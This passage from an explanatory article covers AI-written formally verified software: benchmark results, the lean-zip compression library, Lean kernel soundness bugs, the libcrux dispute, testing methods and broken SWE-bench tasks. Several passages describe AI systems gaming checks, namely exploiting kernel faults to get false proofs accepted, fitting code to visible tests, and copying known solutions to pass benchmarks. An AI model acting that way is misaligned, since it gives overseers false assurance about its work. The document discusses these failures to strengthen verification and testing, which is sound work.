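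The top row shows the figures people usually quote. The bottom row is more relevant to someone who uses one model, and there Claude Opus 4.1 did best in Dafny and GPT-5 did best in the other two languages. Some solved tasks had faulty specifications. In a small sample the researchers read by hand, about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations.

The gap between the columns doesn't show that Dafny is the best language for verified software. Bursuc and colleagues suggest that Verus is harder partly because it requires the programmer to handle the limited size of machine integers, while Dafny's integers are unbounded. Models had mostly been exposed to Lean through mathematics, not software. The procedure also gave them the state of a Lean proof only five times, whereas a person writing Lean sees it constantly.

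Success was higher when the program already existed and the model only had to add the proof. On DafnyBench, a set of 782 such tasks, the best result in June 2024 was 68%. Claude Opus 4.1 reached about 89% in 2025. The paper's abstract reports progress from 68% to 96%, but the 96% counts every task that at least one of several models solved, so it is fairer to compare the 68% with 89%.

Tan tried to improve the search for proofs without changing the model. His system splits a Lean proof into smaller goals and works on each one separately, instead of asking the model to repair the whole proof. On a pilot set of vericoding tasks, this splitting and a component that revises failed proofs together raised the success rate from 46.2% to 69.2%.

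### Starting from a plain-language problem

Success rates are much lower when a model has to write the specification as well. On the VeriContest benchmark, Xie and colleagues gave each model the plain-language problem and one attempt to produce a specification, a program and a proof. GPT-5.5 did best, succeeding on 6.76% of problems. Vempaty and colleagues cite 5.51% for the same model on 687 LeetCode problems from the benchmark.

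The rate is low because all three parts have to be right for the same problem. In the separate tests, GPT-5.5 scored 97.5% on programs and, as noted earlier, 57.2% on specifications. Given a correct specification and program, it completed the proof for 13.8% of the problems. If success on each part were independent of the others, the rate for all three together would be

0.975 × 0.572 × 0.138 = 7.7%,

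which is close to the result. The same sum for Claude Opus 4.7 gives 3.3%, and the model achieved 3.58%. The calculation is rough, because in the full task a model proves its own program against its own specification, but it suggests that the proof was the main obstacle.

Letting the model repair rejected proofs helps. Vempaty and colleagues' pipeline, which does this with Claude Opus 4.7, solved the full task in 535 of 6,870 attempts (7.79%) on the 687 LeetCode problems, compared with the 1.88% they cite for a single try by the same model. They warn that the two figures come from different procedures, so the gap can't all be credited to the pipeline.

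For problems of this size, newer models have largely removed the obstacle. In October 2026, Serbanuta and colleagues reported that agents running Claude Opus 5.5 had proved VeriContest's programs correct in Lean. The agents proved all 1,325 theorems that made up the specifications. They could submit each proof for an official check up to 40 times, but 944 passed on the first submission and none needed more than seven.

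One exercise is to write a program that reverses the digits of a number. After one step on 123, the program has 12 left to process and has stored 3. The agent's invariant is that neither value is negative and that finishing the reversal from this point gives the expected answer. It describes the work still to do, unlike the invariant for the largest number, which describes the work already done. The agent completed the proof in about two minutes and 150 lines of Lean.

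These results don't depend only on the researchers' own verifier. Serbanuta and colleagues also asked Claude Opus 5.5 for Verus proofs of the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs. It proved 49 of them within ten attempts each, including 18 on the first try. The reference proofs had been public since May, so the model may have seen them in training. This is less of a concern for the Lean proofs because no Lean proof of these theorems had existed before, though a model could still have remembered a useful invariant from the Verus version.

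Another reason for caution is that Xie and colleagues usually dropped a problem from the benchmark if neither an AI agent nor a human expert could complete a proof in about 40 minutes. A perfect score on the remaining problems is therefore weak evidence that a system can handle programs whose proofs are hard to find.

With GPT-5.5's programs and specifications instead of the benchmark's, even a perfect prover would have produced a fully correct result on only about 56% of the problems (0.975 × 0.572). For short exercises, the main difficulty is therefore now writing the specification rather than the proof.

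### How AI agents built lean-zip

Lean-zip is a larger piece of software that AI agents both wrote and proved. It is a Lean version of zlib, a widely used library for compressing data. Kim Morrison, an engineer at the non-profit that develops Lean, ran the experiment with Claude, which had no special training in proving theorems. According to kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers*, ten agents did the work. De Moura describes four steps:

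1. The agents wrote a clear, readable version of zlib in Lean.
2. They ran it on the library's existing tests, and it passed.
3. They proved theorems about it.
4. They began writing a faster version and proving that it gives the same results as the readable one. This step was unfinished when de Moura wrote about it in February 2026.

The main theorem concerns a round trip. In ordinary notation, it states that

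decompress(compress(*data*, *level*)) = *data*

for every compression level and any data smaller than 1 GiB, or 1,073,741,824 bytes. De Moura explains that the size limit was a convenience for the proof. The agents had used a counter to bound the number of steps, and 1 GiB was enough to complete the argument. He expected that a human engineer would have removed the limit. A later version of the theorem, in the Lean presentation, lets the user set a maximum output size and holds for any data that fits within it.

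The theorem guarantees that the two functions undo each other. Two functions that returned their input unchanged would also satisfy it, so it doesn't establish that the compressed data is any smaller. Nor does it show that other zlib programs can read the result. The evidence for that comes from the library's tests, which cover only some inputs. (The bugs that people later found around lean-zip were in code outside the proof.)

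De Moura says the work took "minimal human guidance", but he gives no hours or costs. People still chose the library and set up the experiment. Other accounts suggest the amount of guidance varies. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* found that an earlier version of the coding agent Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps alone but still needed an expert as a "project manager".

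Senjak (2018) had already written a compression program for Deflate, the format at the core of zlib, and proved in Coq (a proof assistant now called Rocq) that decompression reverses it. He believed this was the first such proof. Lean-zip adds evidence that general-purpose AI agents can produce a proof of this kind with little help.

### What a proof costs

The best-known human-written proof of a large program is for seL4, a small operating-system kernel. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C when its developers announced the proof in 2009. The proof had about 200,000 lines and took roughly 20 person-years, including work on new tools. Tan says that proofs are usually 3 to 10 times as long as the code and that large projects often take experts years.

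Serbanuta and colleagues spent $1,792 on their 1,325 proofs. The median proof cost $1.20 and took 3.4 minutes, and the slowest took just over an hour. Three agents working in parallel finished the run in about 35 hours. In a second run, a cheaper model, GPT-6 Luna, tried each theorem first and proved 1,146 of them. Claude Opus 5.5 proved the remaining 179, and the recorded cost fell to $643.

Small models have improved quickly as well. On a sample of ten theorems, Claude Haiku 4.5 failed all 43 attempts, while its successor, Haiku 5.5, succeeded in 48 of 50.

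Together, the VeriContest programs contain about four times as much code as seL4 did, but that doesn't mean AI could now verify such a kernel for a few hundred dollars. Each program stands alone, so its proof can ignore the others. The parts of a kernel share memory and other resources, so its proof must also show that a change made by one part doesn't break a property another relies on. The cost of proving many small programs doesn't include this work.

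There are fewer figures for larger proofs, and people did part of the work in each case. The Lean presentation describes how the computer scientist Ilya Sergey used Claude to verify the borrow checker of Move, a language for programs that run on blockchains. A borrow checker enforces rules about which parts of a program may use a piece of data. The proof has 39,000 lines and took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. Claude repaired proofs and handled routine cases, but new proof strategies still required human insight.

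De Moura reports that one person working with an AI agent took three weeks to write a 25,000-line Lean proof of the Prime Number Theorem, which describes how primes become rarer as numbers get larger. An earlier version took dozens of people more than a year. The later project had that version to learn from, so AI may not account for the whole difference.

Results on parts of real software are less encouraging. Tan built a benchmark from a project to verify a Rust cryptography library that the messaging service Signal uses. He describes his first results on it as weak, although the same system had done well on small vericoding tasks.

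### Which programs suit the method

Formal verification suits programs with a requirement that can be stated exactly and matters on every input, such as programs for compression, cryptography and reading file formats. De Moura also points out that a slow but obviously correct program can serve as the specification for a fast one. The programmer then proves that both programs always give the same result, instead of describing the right answer in logic. Lean-zip's last step uses this method.

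The problems Xie and colleagues excluded from VeriContest give an idea of what is difficult to verify. They screened 3,654 programming problems and excluded 2,294. The most common reason, in 1,019 cases, was a feature their version of the method could not handle, such as floating-point arithmetic, which computers use for approximate decimal numbers. Another 897 needed complex data structures. Most of these exclusions reflect the limits of Verus and of the project's budget, so better tools could make some of the problems feasible.

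Of the 1,360 problems attempted, 354 failed. The largest group of failures, 159 problems, required finding the best possible answer, such as the fewest coins that add up to a given amount. The length of a program is a poor guide to how hard it is to prove correct. A program for the coin problem may take a few lines, and checking that the coins add up is easy, but a proof must also show that no other combination uses fewer. For some sets of coins, always taking the largest one that fits gives the wrong answer. With coins of 1, 3 and 4, this method makes 6 from three coins (4, 1, 1) instead of two 3s.

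Programs that run on many computers at once can also be verified, though this is harder because messages can arrive in many different orders. De Moura describes a Lean-based tool, Veil, whose developers proved that a protocol called Rabia keeps any number of computers in agreement. While doing so, they found an inconsistency, which two other tools had not detected, in an earlier verification.

Some requirements concern properties that ordinary program logic leaves out, such as timing. A cryptographic program may give the right answer but take slightly longer for some secret keys than for others, which can reveal the key to an attacker. To rule this out, a proof needs a model of how the program's timing depends on its data. A proof can also cover the code around the preterm-birth model, such as a routine that converts units or keeps each patient's measurements together, but it can't show that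 the model's predictions are right.

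## What a machine-checked proof leaves unproved

Lean accepted the proof that lean-zip's compression and decompression functions undo each other. Someone who wants to use lean-zip on ZIP files from strangers still has to check what the proof covers and what it assumes. An auditor can work through the following questions in order.

1. Which theorem did the agents prove? The round-trip theorem concerns only compressed data that lean-zip made itself, from originals smaller than 1 GiB. If a file comes from another program, or from an attacker who put it together byte by byte, the theorem allows the decompressor to return anything.
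2. Which assumptions does the proof use? The command `#print axioms`, followed by the theorem's name, produces Lean's report on them. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* treats the three standard axioms as harmless. With any other axiom on the list, the theorem is only as trustworthy as that axiom. Anyone who has lean-zip's code can run this check.
3. Which code does it cover? The proofs cover the functions that compress and decompress data. They don't cover the archive parser, which reads a ZIP file's table of contents and extracts the files. According to Gopinathan (2026), in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, there are no theorems about it at all.
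4. Which checker accepted the proof? Lean's kernel did, and the kernel is a program that can have faults of its own. The version matters, because later versions correct faults in earlier ones.
5. What runs underneath? The kernel checks definitions written in Lean, but the computer runs C code that Lean's compiler generates from them. That code needs a runtime (a supporting library that reserves memory and reads files), an operating system and a processor.

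In lean-zip, the proof covers the compression functions but not the archive parser. The line between covered and uncovered code is called the verification boundary. The proof also relies on a trusted base of components it doesn't prove correct, including the kernel, compiler, runtime, operating system and processor. A fault in the archive parser leaves the compression theorem as true and useful as before. A fault in the runtime is more serious because it can make the verified functions behave incorrectly.

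### What fuzzing found in lean-zip

In April 2026, Gopinathan had a Claude agent fuzz lean-zip, which means running it on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs and watching for crashes. The agent worked on a copy without theorems, specifications or documentation, because signs that the code was verified might have led it to stop early. Gopinathan also removed the optional link to the original C library, so that any fault would come from the Lean version.

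The agent ran 16 fuzzers in parallel for about 19 hours, with tools that detect illegal use of memory. It also wrote 48 attack files modelled on known faults in zlib. In 105,823,818 runs, it found four inputs that crashed the program. These exposed two faults, both outside the verified code.

The first fault, in Lean's runtime, was a buffer overflow, where a program writes more data to a block of memory than the block can hold. When a Lean program requests an array of *n* bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + *n* bytes, including 24 for its own records. On a 64-bit machine, sums wrap around to 0 at 2^64, so a request for 2^64 − 1 bytes reserves only 23. The program then reads the file into a space far too small. The fault lay in the trusted base and affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time. A fix was awaiting approval when Gopinathan wrote.

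The second fault, a denial of service, was in the archive parser, which was outside the verification boundary. The parser tried to allocate as much memory as the size stated in the file. A 156-byte file with a stated size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) made the program run out of memory and stop. The ordinary `unzip` program first compares the stated size with the file's real size. Both faults began with the same unchecked number, so this comparison would also have stopped the attack on the runtime, at least through lean-zip.

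Readers and writers can easily lose track of which code has been verified. Gopinathan describes the code given to the agent as "purely the verified code", although it included the unverified archive parser.

The round-trip theorem doesn't explain the absence of memory faults in lean-zip's own code, because it concerns the data the functions return, not how they use memory. The main reason is probably the Lean language, which is designed to stop a program from reading past the end of an array. The agent, which didn't know about the proofs, came to the same view. The archive parser, which has no theorems, also had no memory fault of its own. The tools Gopinathan lists detect crashes and illegal memory use, so they could have missed a run that only returned the wrong data.

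Gopinathan compares the result with a 2011 study in which Yang and colleagues used a tool called Csmith to test C compilers, including CompCert. CompCert has machine-checked proofs for its optimisation passes, the steps that rewrite a program to run faster. Csmith found no bugs in those passes but found some in the unverified front end, which reads the source code. In both studies the proofs held, and a tester with limited time would have done best to spend it on the rest of the program.

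### Checking the checker

The Lean Language Reference gives different advice for honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, and malicious ones, which exploit the system. It counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. This makes sense even if the AI system has no bad intentions, because a system that keeps trying until the kernel accepts something can succeed through a fault in the kernel, which may be easier to find than a valid argument.

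For malicious proofs, the guidance recommends a tool called the comparator. Whoever wants the theorem proved first writes its statement in a file of their own. The tool's documentation, Lean's *Comparator*, describes what happens next:

- The comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that keeps the submission's code away from the rest of the computer.
- It compares the theorem in the submission, including every definition the theorem uses, with the trusted copy.
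- It rejects any proof that uses an axiom outside a permitted list.
- It exports the proof and has Lean's kernel check it again outside the sandbox. The user can add a second check by nanoda, a kernel that another developer wrote independently in the language Rust.

The user must not have built the submitted file beforehand, because Lean code can run arbitrary commands during a build and could have altered the trusted copy.

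Even when a proof passes every check, people still have to settle some questions. Suppose the task is to state whether the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem, is true, and to prove the answer. A system could define its answer as "the Riemann hypothesis" and correctly prove that this answer is equivalent to the hypothesis, without determining whether it is true. The documentation therefore calls for an additional check, possibly by a person, whenever a submission supplies a definition as well as a proof. This applies to an AI-written program submitted with a proof, though a complete specification leaves little room for such tricks.

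Several faults that came to light between July and September 2026 tested these measures. Each could make Lean accept a false theorem. Most appear in the release notes *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) and *Lean 4.34.0* (2026). The security company Trail of Bits describes another in *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*.

| Fault | Fixed in | AI's part | What catches a false proof |
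|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile code running in the same process could trick the kernel | 4.32.1, 22 July | Patrick Hulin found it with help from GPT-5.6 Sol | The comparator |
| The kernel left out a type check | 4.32.2, 28 July | Ramana Kumar had AI assistance with a false proof that exploited it | An up-to-date nanoda |
| Compiled code disagreed with its logical definition | 4.34.0, 14 September | Trail of Bits found it while using GPT-5.6 | The list of permitted axioms |
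| The kernel's answers could depend on earlier questions | 4.34.0 | OpenAI's internal models found it | nanoda |
| The kernel let through a term it should have rejected | 4.34.0 | OpenAI's internal models found it | Probably lean4lean, another kernel, but not nanoda |
| A counter in the runtime could overflow | 4.34.0 | OpenAI's internal models found it | Any kernel that doesn't use Lean's runtime |

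The release between these, *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), fixed more kernel bugs, including another that could get past the comparator unless the user had also enabled an external checker such as nanoda.

The trusted copy of the statement protects against submissions that change the meaning of the theorem. It would not have caught any of these faults, because a false proof could leave the statement unchanged. The sandbox and the second check outside it made the fault of 22 July harmless, because that fault could be exploited only if the submission's code ran alongside the kernel.

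A second kernel gives the strongest protection, but the fault of 28 July showed that one proof can exploit separate faults in both kernels. Three days earlier, Kumar had published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known unsolved problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean's kernel accepted the proof, and so did a week-old copy of nanoda. According to the developers' postmortem, quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, nanoda made the check that Lean's kernel had left out, but the old copy had an unrelated fault that the proof also exploited. The developers published a fix for Lean's kernel an hour after Gopinathan reported the problem, and nanoda's fault had already been corrected. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

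If two kernels each accepted one false proof in a million, and their errors were independent, both would accept only one in a trillion. This calculation works for accidental mistakes, but it doesn't apply to a search that can use information about both kernels to combine their faults in one proof.

The choice of second kernel also matters. *Lean4Lean* (2024) argued for bringing back external checkers, because soundness bugs tend to occur where the developer didn't foresee a problem and so didn't test for it. The paper's kernel, lean4lean, is written in Lean and took its treatment of some definitions from the official kernel, so it shared the fault of 28 July, a fault that nanoda didn't have. In September, nanoda accepted a false proof that the release notes suggest lean4lean would have rejected. Someone checking an important proof from an untrusted source has reason to run current versions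 of both.

These faults give little reason to doubt ordinary Lean proofs. The release notes describe inputs that someone has to construct on purpose, and nothing suggests that lean-zip's agents did so. Other proof assistants, including Isabelle, have had soundness bugs too, as Machine Logic notes in *Why is it all in the kernel?*. But AI models can now find such faults quickly, so relying on an old version of a checker is riskier than it used to be.

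The fault Trail of Bits reported may be the most relevant one for verified software, although it was not a kernel bug. Lean has a function that cuts a piece out of a string, and at extremely large positions its compiled version gave a different answer from its logical definition. Mathematicians can avoid the problem by rejecting proofs that rely on compiled code, since those proofs use an extra axiom. That check doesn't protect users of a verified program, because they run the compiled code. The program's theorem could use only the standard axioms and be true of the logical definition while the compiled program did something else. Trail of Bits reports that Lean's developers merged a fix for the related memory fault within about three hours and corrected the mismatch within five days.

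The trusted base also includes software that few Lean users have heard of, such as GMP, a library for arithmetic on very large numbers. Since September, building Lean has required GMP 6.3.0 or later. Bugs in earlier versions could make Lean accept wrong results in rare cases.

### The dispute over libcrux

Since February 2026, Cryspen and Symbolic Software have been arguing over which parts of libcrux, a cryptographic library that Cryspen developed, are formally verified. The library includes two methods designed to withstand quantum computers: ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures. Cryspen also maintained hpke-rs, which encrypts messages to a recipient's public key. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) quotes marketing that called libcrux "formally verified" and promised "the highest level of assurance".

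*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities in the two libraries. Nine were in unverified code, and one of these caused real decryption failures in the messaging service Signal. Another vulnerability, in hpke-rs, resembles the overflow in Lean's runtime. The library gave each message a number that must never repeat, but its counter returned to 0 after 4,294,967,296 messages. Depending on the cipher, a repeated number can let an attacker read or forge messages. RustSec (2026), a database of security advisories, rates this fault critical, at 9.3 out of 10.

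A third fault made a safety check useless. When checking an ML-DSA signature, a program must reject it if certain values are too large. In one version of ML-DSA the limit should be 130,994, but libcrux used 262,066. The values can't exceed 131,072, so the check could never reject anything. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in CE Labs' libcrux* (2026) reports that this code was in a module whose proofs the build skipped, and that the developers corrected it in March.

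Kobeissi places the other four vulnerabilities inside the boundary, in specifications and proofs. His company describes the first three in *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code*.

- The specification of a decompression step in ML-KEM rounds wrongly. To round a division to the nearest whole number, a program adds half the divisor first. The specification always adds 1,664, which is the right amount for the neighbouring function, where the divisor is 3,329. With a divisor of 2, decompressing 0 gives 1,664 / 2 = 832 instead of 0.
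- The specification of ML-KEM encryption leaves out a conversion, so it adds numbers that are in two different representations.
- A lemma (a helper theorem) states that certain 12-bit numbers, which range from 0 to 4,095, fit into a single bit.
- A specification used in the ML-DSA proofs is supposed to multiply two numbers but multiplies the first by itself.

The lemma is false, so a working verifier should have rejected it. But to save time, the project's normal build accepted the proofs in slow modules without checking them. The documentation listed this module as fully verified, while a comment at the top of the file gave its status as "lax". The build also skipped the proofs that would have compared the two faulty ML-KEM specifications with the code, so those faults stayed hidden too. The multiplication error survived because the solver used unproved assumptions about the faulty definition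 instead of the definition itself.

Cryspen's co-founder replied on 12 February, before Kobeissi's company had published these four findings. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) accepts that a proof covers only the verified modules and that users must trust the compiler and the verification tools. An older library, HACL*, supports his view that verification lets testers concentrate on a small part of the code. It contains about 135,000 lines of code generated from verified sources and 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code, little more than 1% of the total. In nine years its developers twice found errors in the specifications, but users more often found bugs in the connecting code. He wrote that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" of libcrux.

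Whether the four findings refute that sentence depends on what counts as verified code. Symbolic Software says that libcrux's running code was correct where the two ML-KEM specifications were wrong, and that the multiplication error does not affect running code either. The lemma is a false statement about a function, not a fault in the function. So Kobeissi has not shown that code with a complete, checked proof gives wrong results. He has shown that some of the proofs Cryspen's documentation presented as finished were unchecked. Anyone who had tested libcrux less thoroughly because of those proofs would have been misled. (Both sides have a commercial interest, since Symbolic Software sells audits and Cryspen sells verification.)

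The two sides now agree on much of the rest. Cryspen's security advisories *GHSA-435g-fcv3-8j26* (2026) and *GHSA-g433-pq76-6cmf* (2026) credit Kobeissi with first reporting several of the faults they address. The blog flyingpenguin, which takes his side, reports in *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw* that Cryspen adopted his severity ratings in March. It also quotes Bhargavan as saying "we did not do great with these advisories".

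The disagreement over the boundary remains. Kobeissi's latest revision, dated 25 June, still counts four vulnerabilities inside it. It calls the developer CE Labs, a company that Cryspen spun off that day, according to Cryspen's *Announcing CE Labs* (2026). In April, Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) had extended the criticism to the program that translates libcrux's Rust code into the proof language, because a proof about a faulty translation doesn't apply to the original code.

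Kobeissi found the same types of failure in a verified library from Amazon. The two projects differed in whether they ran the proofs automatically and in how clearly they documented what the proofs covered. Someone judging a verified library should therefore run the proofs with every option for skipping them switched off, and compare the result with the documentation.

Despite the faults in libcrux, proofs can catch errors that testing is likely to miss. When Apple verified its own versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, it found that an early version of its ML-DSA code lacked a step, which could have led to wrong output in rare cases. Conventional testing would probably have missed the fault, according to Help Net Security's *Apple makes its quantum-resistant encryption open source* (2026). Apple corrected it before release and still recommends combining proofs with conventional testing.

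### Properties that nobody stated

Most of the theorems discussed so far are functional, meaning they concern the result a program returns. A program can return the right result and still take too long, use too much memory or reveal a secret. A proof rules out these failures only if someone has stated their absence as a requirement.

A proof that a program ends sets no limit on how long it takes. A routine could sort twenty numbers by trying every possible order until it found the right one. It would always end with a correct list, so it would meet the specification for sorting, but it might need more than two quintillion attempts.

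Memory causes a similar problem. Suppose someone proved that lean-zip's archive parser extracts every valid archive correctly and returns an error for every invalid one. The 156-byte file could still crash the program, because Lean's logic sets no limit on how much memory a function can use, but the computer running it does. To rule out the crash, the theorem would have to include a memory limit, for instance that the parser never requests more bytes than the file contains.

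Timing leaks are harder to exclude because they can appear after the proof is complete. Programmers write cryptographic code to take the same time for every secret key. Bhargavan warns that a compiler may rewrite such code to run faster and make its running time depend on the key. Theorems about the code's results would still hold, because the results don't change. Cryspen does not prove that its compiled programs resist timing attacks, and it asks users who are worried about them to get in touch first. Such a proof would require analysing the compiled program itself, and Bhargavan says the company plans to work with researchers who do this. Apple protects its code against timing attacks and may randomise some internal computations to make them harder.

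In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) use AI agents to verify a small operating system, xv6, against a detailed model of a computer that includes interrupts, memory address translation and power failures. This removes many assumptions about how the machine behaves, but the proof still depends on the real chip behaving like the model.

A proof about a program does not cover the device that the program controls. A programmer can prove that the software in an insulin pump calculates the right dose from a glucose reading. The proof takes the reading as given and ends with the command to the motor. If the sensor reads too high or the tube is blocked, the patient gets the wrong dose even though the program is correct. An engineer can find these faults only by testing the pump.

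## Testing generated code without a proof

Most AI-written code comes without a proof. Instead, someone tests it by running it on selected inputs and comparing the results with an oracle, the source of the right answers. Testing methods differ in who chooses the inputs and what serves as the oracle. The function that returns the largest number in a list is simple enough to illustrate all of them.

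### Six methods on one small function

The most common method is to test chosen examples. A programmer picks an input, works out the answer and writes both down, for example that [5, 3, 7] should give 7 and [9] should give 9. The programmer's working is the oracle. Chosen examples suit requirements that are easier to illustrate than to define, such as the layout of an invoice, and inputs the programmer already knows are awkward. After fixing a bug, a programmer can add a test with the input that exposed it, which will show if the bug returns.

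An AI system that can see the tests may fit its code to them. A function that returns 7 for [5, 3, 7], 9 for [9] and 0 for everything else would pass both. Hidden tests guard against this. The programmer keeps back some examples, such as [2, 9, 4], and runs them only on the finished program. They need the same kind of oracle as other examples, and they are the right choice whenever an AI system can keep changing its code until the tests pass. Once the system has learned why a hidden test failed, the programmer needs a new one. (Held-out patient data does the same job for a fitted model.)

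In property-based testing, a tool generates hundreds or thousands of random inputs and checks a condition that every correct result must meet. For a function that returns the largest number in a list, the condition is the postcondition given earlier: no element exceeds the result, and the result is in the list. Nobody has to work out the expected results, but the condition must be as complete as a good specification. When the tool finds a failure, it usually looks for a simpler input that also fails. If the function wrongly starts its comparison from 0, a failing list of forty negative numbers might shrink to [−1]. The method suits code whose requirement can be stated briefly, especially if a proof would take too much work.

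Fuzzing, the method that found the two faults around lean-zip, needs hardly any oracle. It checks only that the program doesn't crash, hang or touch memory that doesn't belong to it. Many fuzzers are coverage-guided, meaning they keep any input that triggers code no earlier input reached, and then vary that input further. A fuzzer would soon give the largest-number function an empty list and report a crash. A person would then have to decide whether a caller could ever pass an empty list. Fuzzing is the right choice for code that reads files or messages from strangers, but it won't detect a wrong answer that causes no crash.

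If a trusted program for the same task exists, a tester can run it and the generated code on the same inputs and compare the outputs. This is differential testing, and the trusted program is the oracle. For the largest-number function, the oracle could sort the list with a well-tried library routine and take the last element. The method works best for translations into another language and for faster versions of slow programs. It can't find a mistake that both programs share, and when their outputs differ, someone has to find out which one is wrong.

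Mutation testing uses the same deliberate faults as the mutation of specifications described earlier, but checks whether the test suite catches them. Suppose the only test is that [5, 3, 7] gives 7. A mutant that skips the second element and a mutant that starts from 0 both still return 7, so both survive. Adding the test that [−4, −2] gives −2 catches both, because the first mutant returns −4 and the second returns 0. The existing tests supply the oracle, but someone has to read the surviving mutants, since a few will behave exactly like the original program. Mutation testing is slow because the suite has to run again for every mutant. It is worth the time when an AI agent has written both the code and the tests, because a suite that accepts almost anything looks the same as a good one until it is run on a wrong program.

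### What a clean run establishes

Suppose a program fails on a share *p* of the inputs it meets in use, and a tester draws *n* inputs independently from the same source. The chance that the program passes on all of them is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For *p* = 0.3% and *n* = 1,000, this is 0.997^1,000, or about 5%. With a higher failure rate, a clean run would be rarer still. A tester who sees no failures in 1,000 draws can therefore put the failure rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. The general formula for the upper limit is

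1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

| Independent draws without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% |

The 95% figure means that a program with a failure rate above the limit passes at most one time in twenty. It is not the probability that a program that passes is good. That probability is lower if the system produces mostly bad programs, for the same reason that an accepted output is less trustworthy on hard tasks.

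Retrying weakens the bound too. If an AI system submits up to twenty unrelated programs, each with a failure rate of 0.3%, and each is tested on 1,000 fresh inputs, the chance that at least one passes on all of them is about 64%. Someone who sees only the successful program would be far too confident in it, so a test report should state how many attempts came before.

The bound also covers only the failures that the oracle can detect. An oracle that detects only crashes, for example, bounds only the crash rate. If the oracle detects half of all failures, 1,000 clean draws put the true failure rate below about 0.6%.

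This calculation holds only if the test inputs are drawn from those that occur in use. A tester who makes up 1,000 lists by hand may put at least one positive number in every list, and the function that starts from 0 would then pass every test. If its users record winter temperatures, and 20% of their lists contain only negative numbers, it will fail on those lists.

Hand-picked inputs are still good for finding faults, though not for estimating how often users will encounter them. An input that occurs once in 10,000 uses has less than a 10% chance of appearing among 1,000 random draws, but a tester who thinks of it can check it with one test.

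A fuzzer's inputs violate the assumption in two ways. Most are damaged or bizarre files that ordinary users would never open, and the inputs are not independent, because the fuzzer makes each one by altering an earlier one. A million variations of a single damaged file may all fail the same first check, and so amount to little more than one test. A billion fuzzing runs without a crash therefore do not show that the failure rate is below three in a billion.

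A program's failure rate depends partly on whether an attacker is choosing its inputs. Suppose a program crashes on only one of the 2^64 possible values of a number in a file's header. Random testing would almost never find that value, and ordinary users would almost never encounter it, but an attacker who has read the code can send it every time. Security therefore depends on whether any such input exists, and no number of passing random tests can rule that out.

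### Tests that reject right answers and accept wrong ones

The most thorough evidence on wrong oracles comes from the benchmarks that developers use to compare AI models. SWE-bench takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task consists of an issue (a reported fault or a request), the code before the project's developers resolved it, and the tests that came with their solution. The model sees the issue and the code but not the tests. Its patch, or set of changes, passes if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking the others. In 2024, OpenAI worked with software engineers to review 1,699 of these tasks, with three reviewers per task, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

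Even that selection contained many faulty tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, which the company's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%, or 82 tasks:

- In 35.5% of the 138, the tests insisted on details that a correct patch didn't need. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the issue never mentions. A patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails at once.
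- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things that nobody had asked for. One issue describes a missing root in an equation solver. The project's developers had fixed that fault together with two others, and the tests check all three.
- The other 5.1% had various faults.

The 59.4% rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, because tasks that a strong model keeps failing are more likely to have faulty tests. The 82 tasks are 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks, 362 of which the audit did not cover.

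Some passes were doubtful as well. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't specify. The model's written reasoning included the fact that the project had added this parameter in a later version, so the model had evidently seen the answer in training. The patch can still serve someone who only needs this bug fixed, but the pass is poor evidence that the model could fix a new one.

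OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the second audit, in which an automatic filter first flagged 286 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In a separate review, five engineers checked each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI reports the share of broken tasks as "about 30%", which is between the two results.

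Some of these tests rejected correct patches, as in the first audit, while others covered so little of the requested feature that an incomplete patch could pass. The engineers most often chose low coverage as the fault for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, but the agents found it in only 4.1%, the largest disagreement between them. Missing tests are probably harder to notice than overly strict ones, which produce rejected patches that someone can investigate.

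The benchmark's scores suggest the same. The best result on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, only 70% are sound, so a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It could have passed them with an incomplete patch, a lucky guess at an unstated requirement, or knowledge of the original solution. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking service Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded history.

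OpenAI sells models that these benchmarks grade, so it benefits from the finding that some of the models' failures were not real. But Epoch AI, a research organisation, also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

### Would the maintainers accept the patch?

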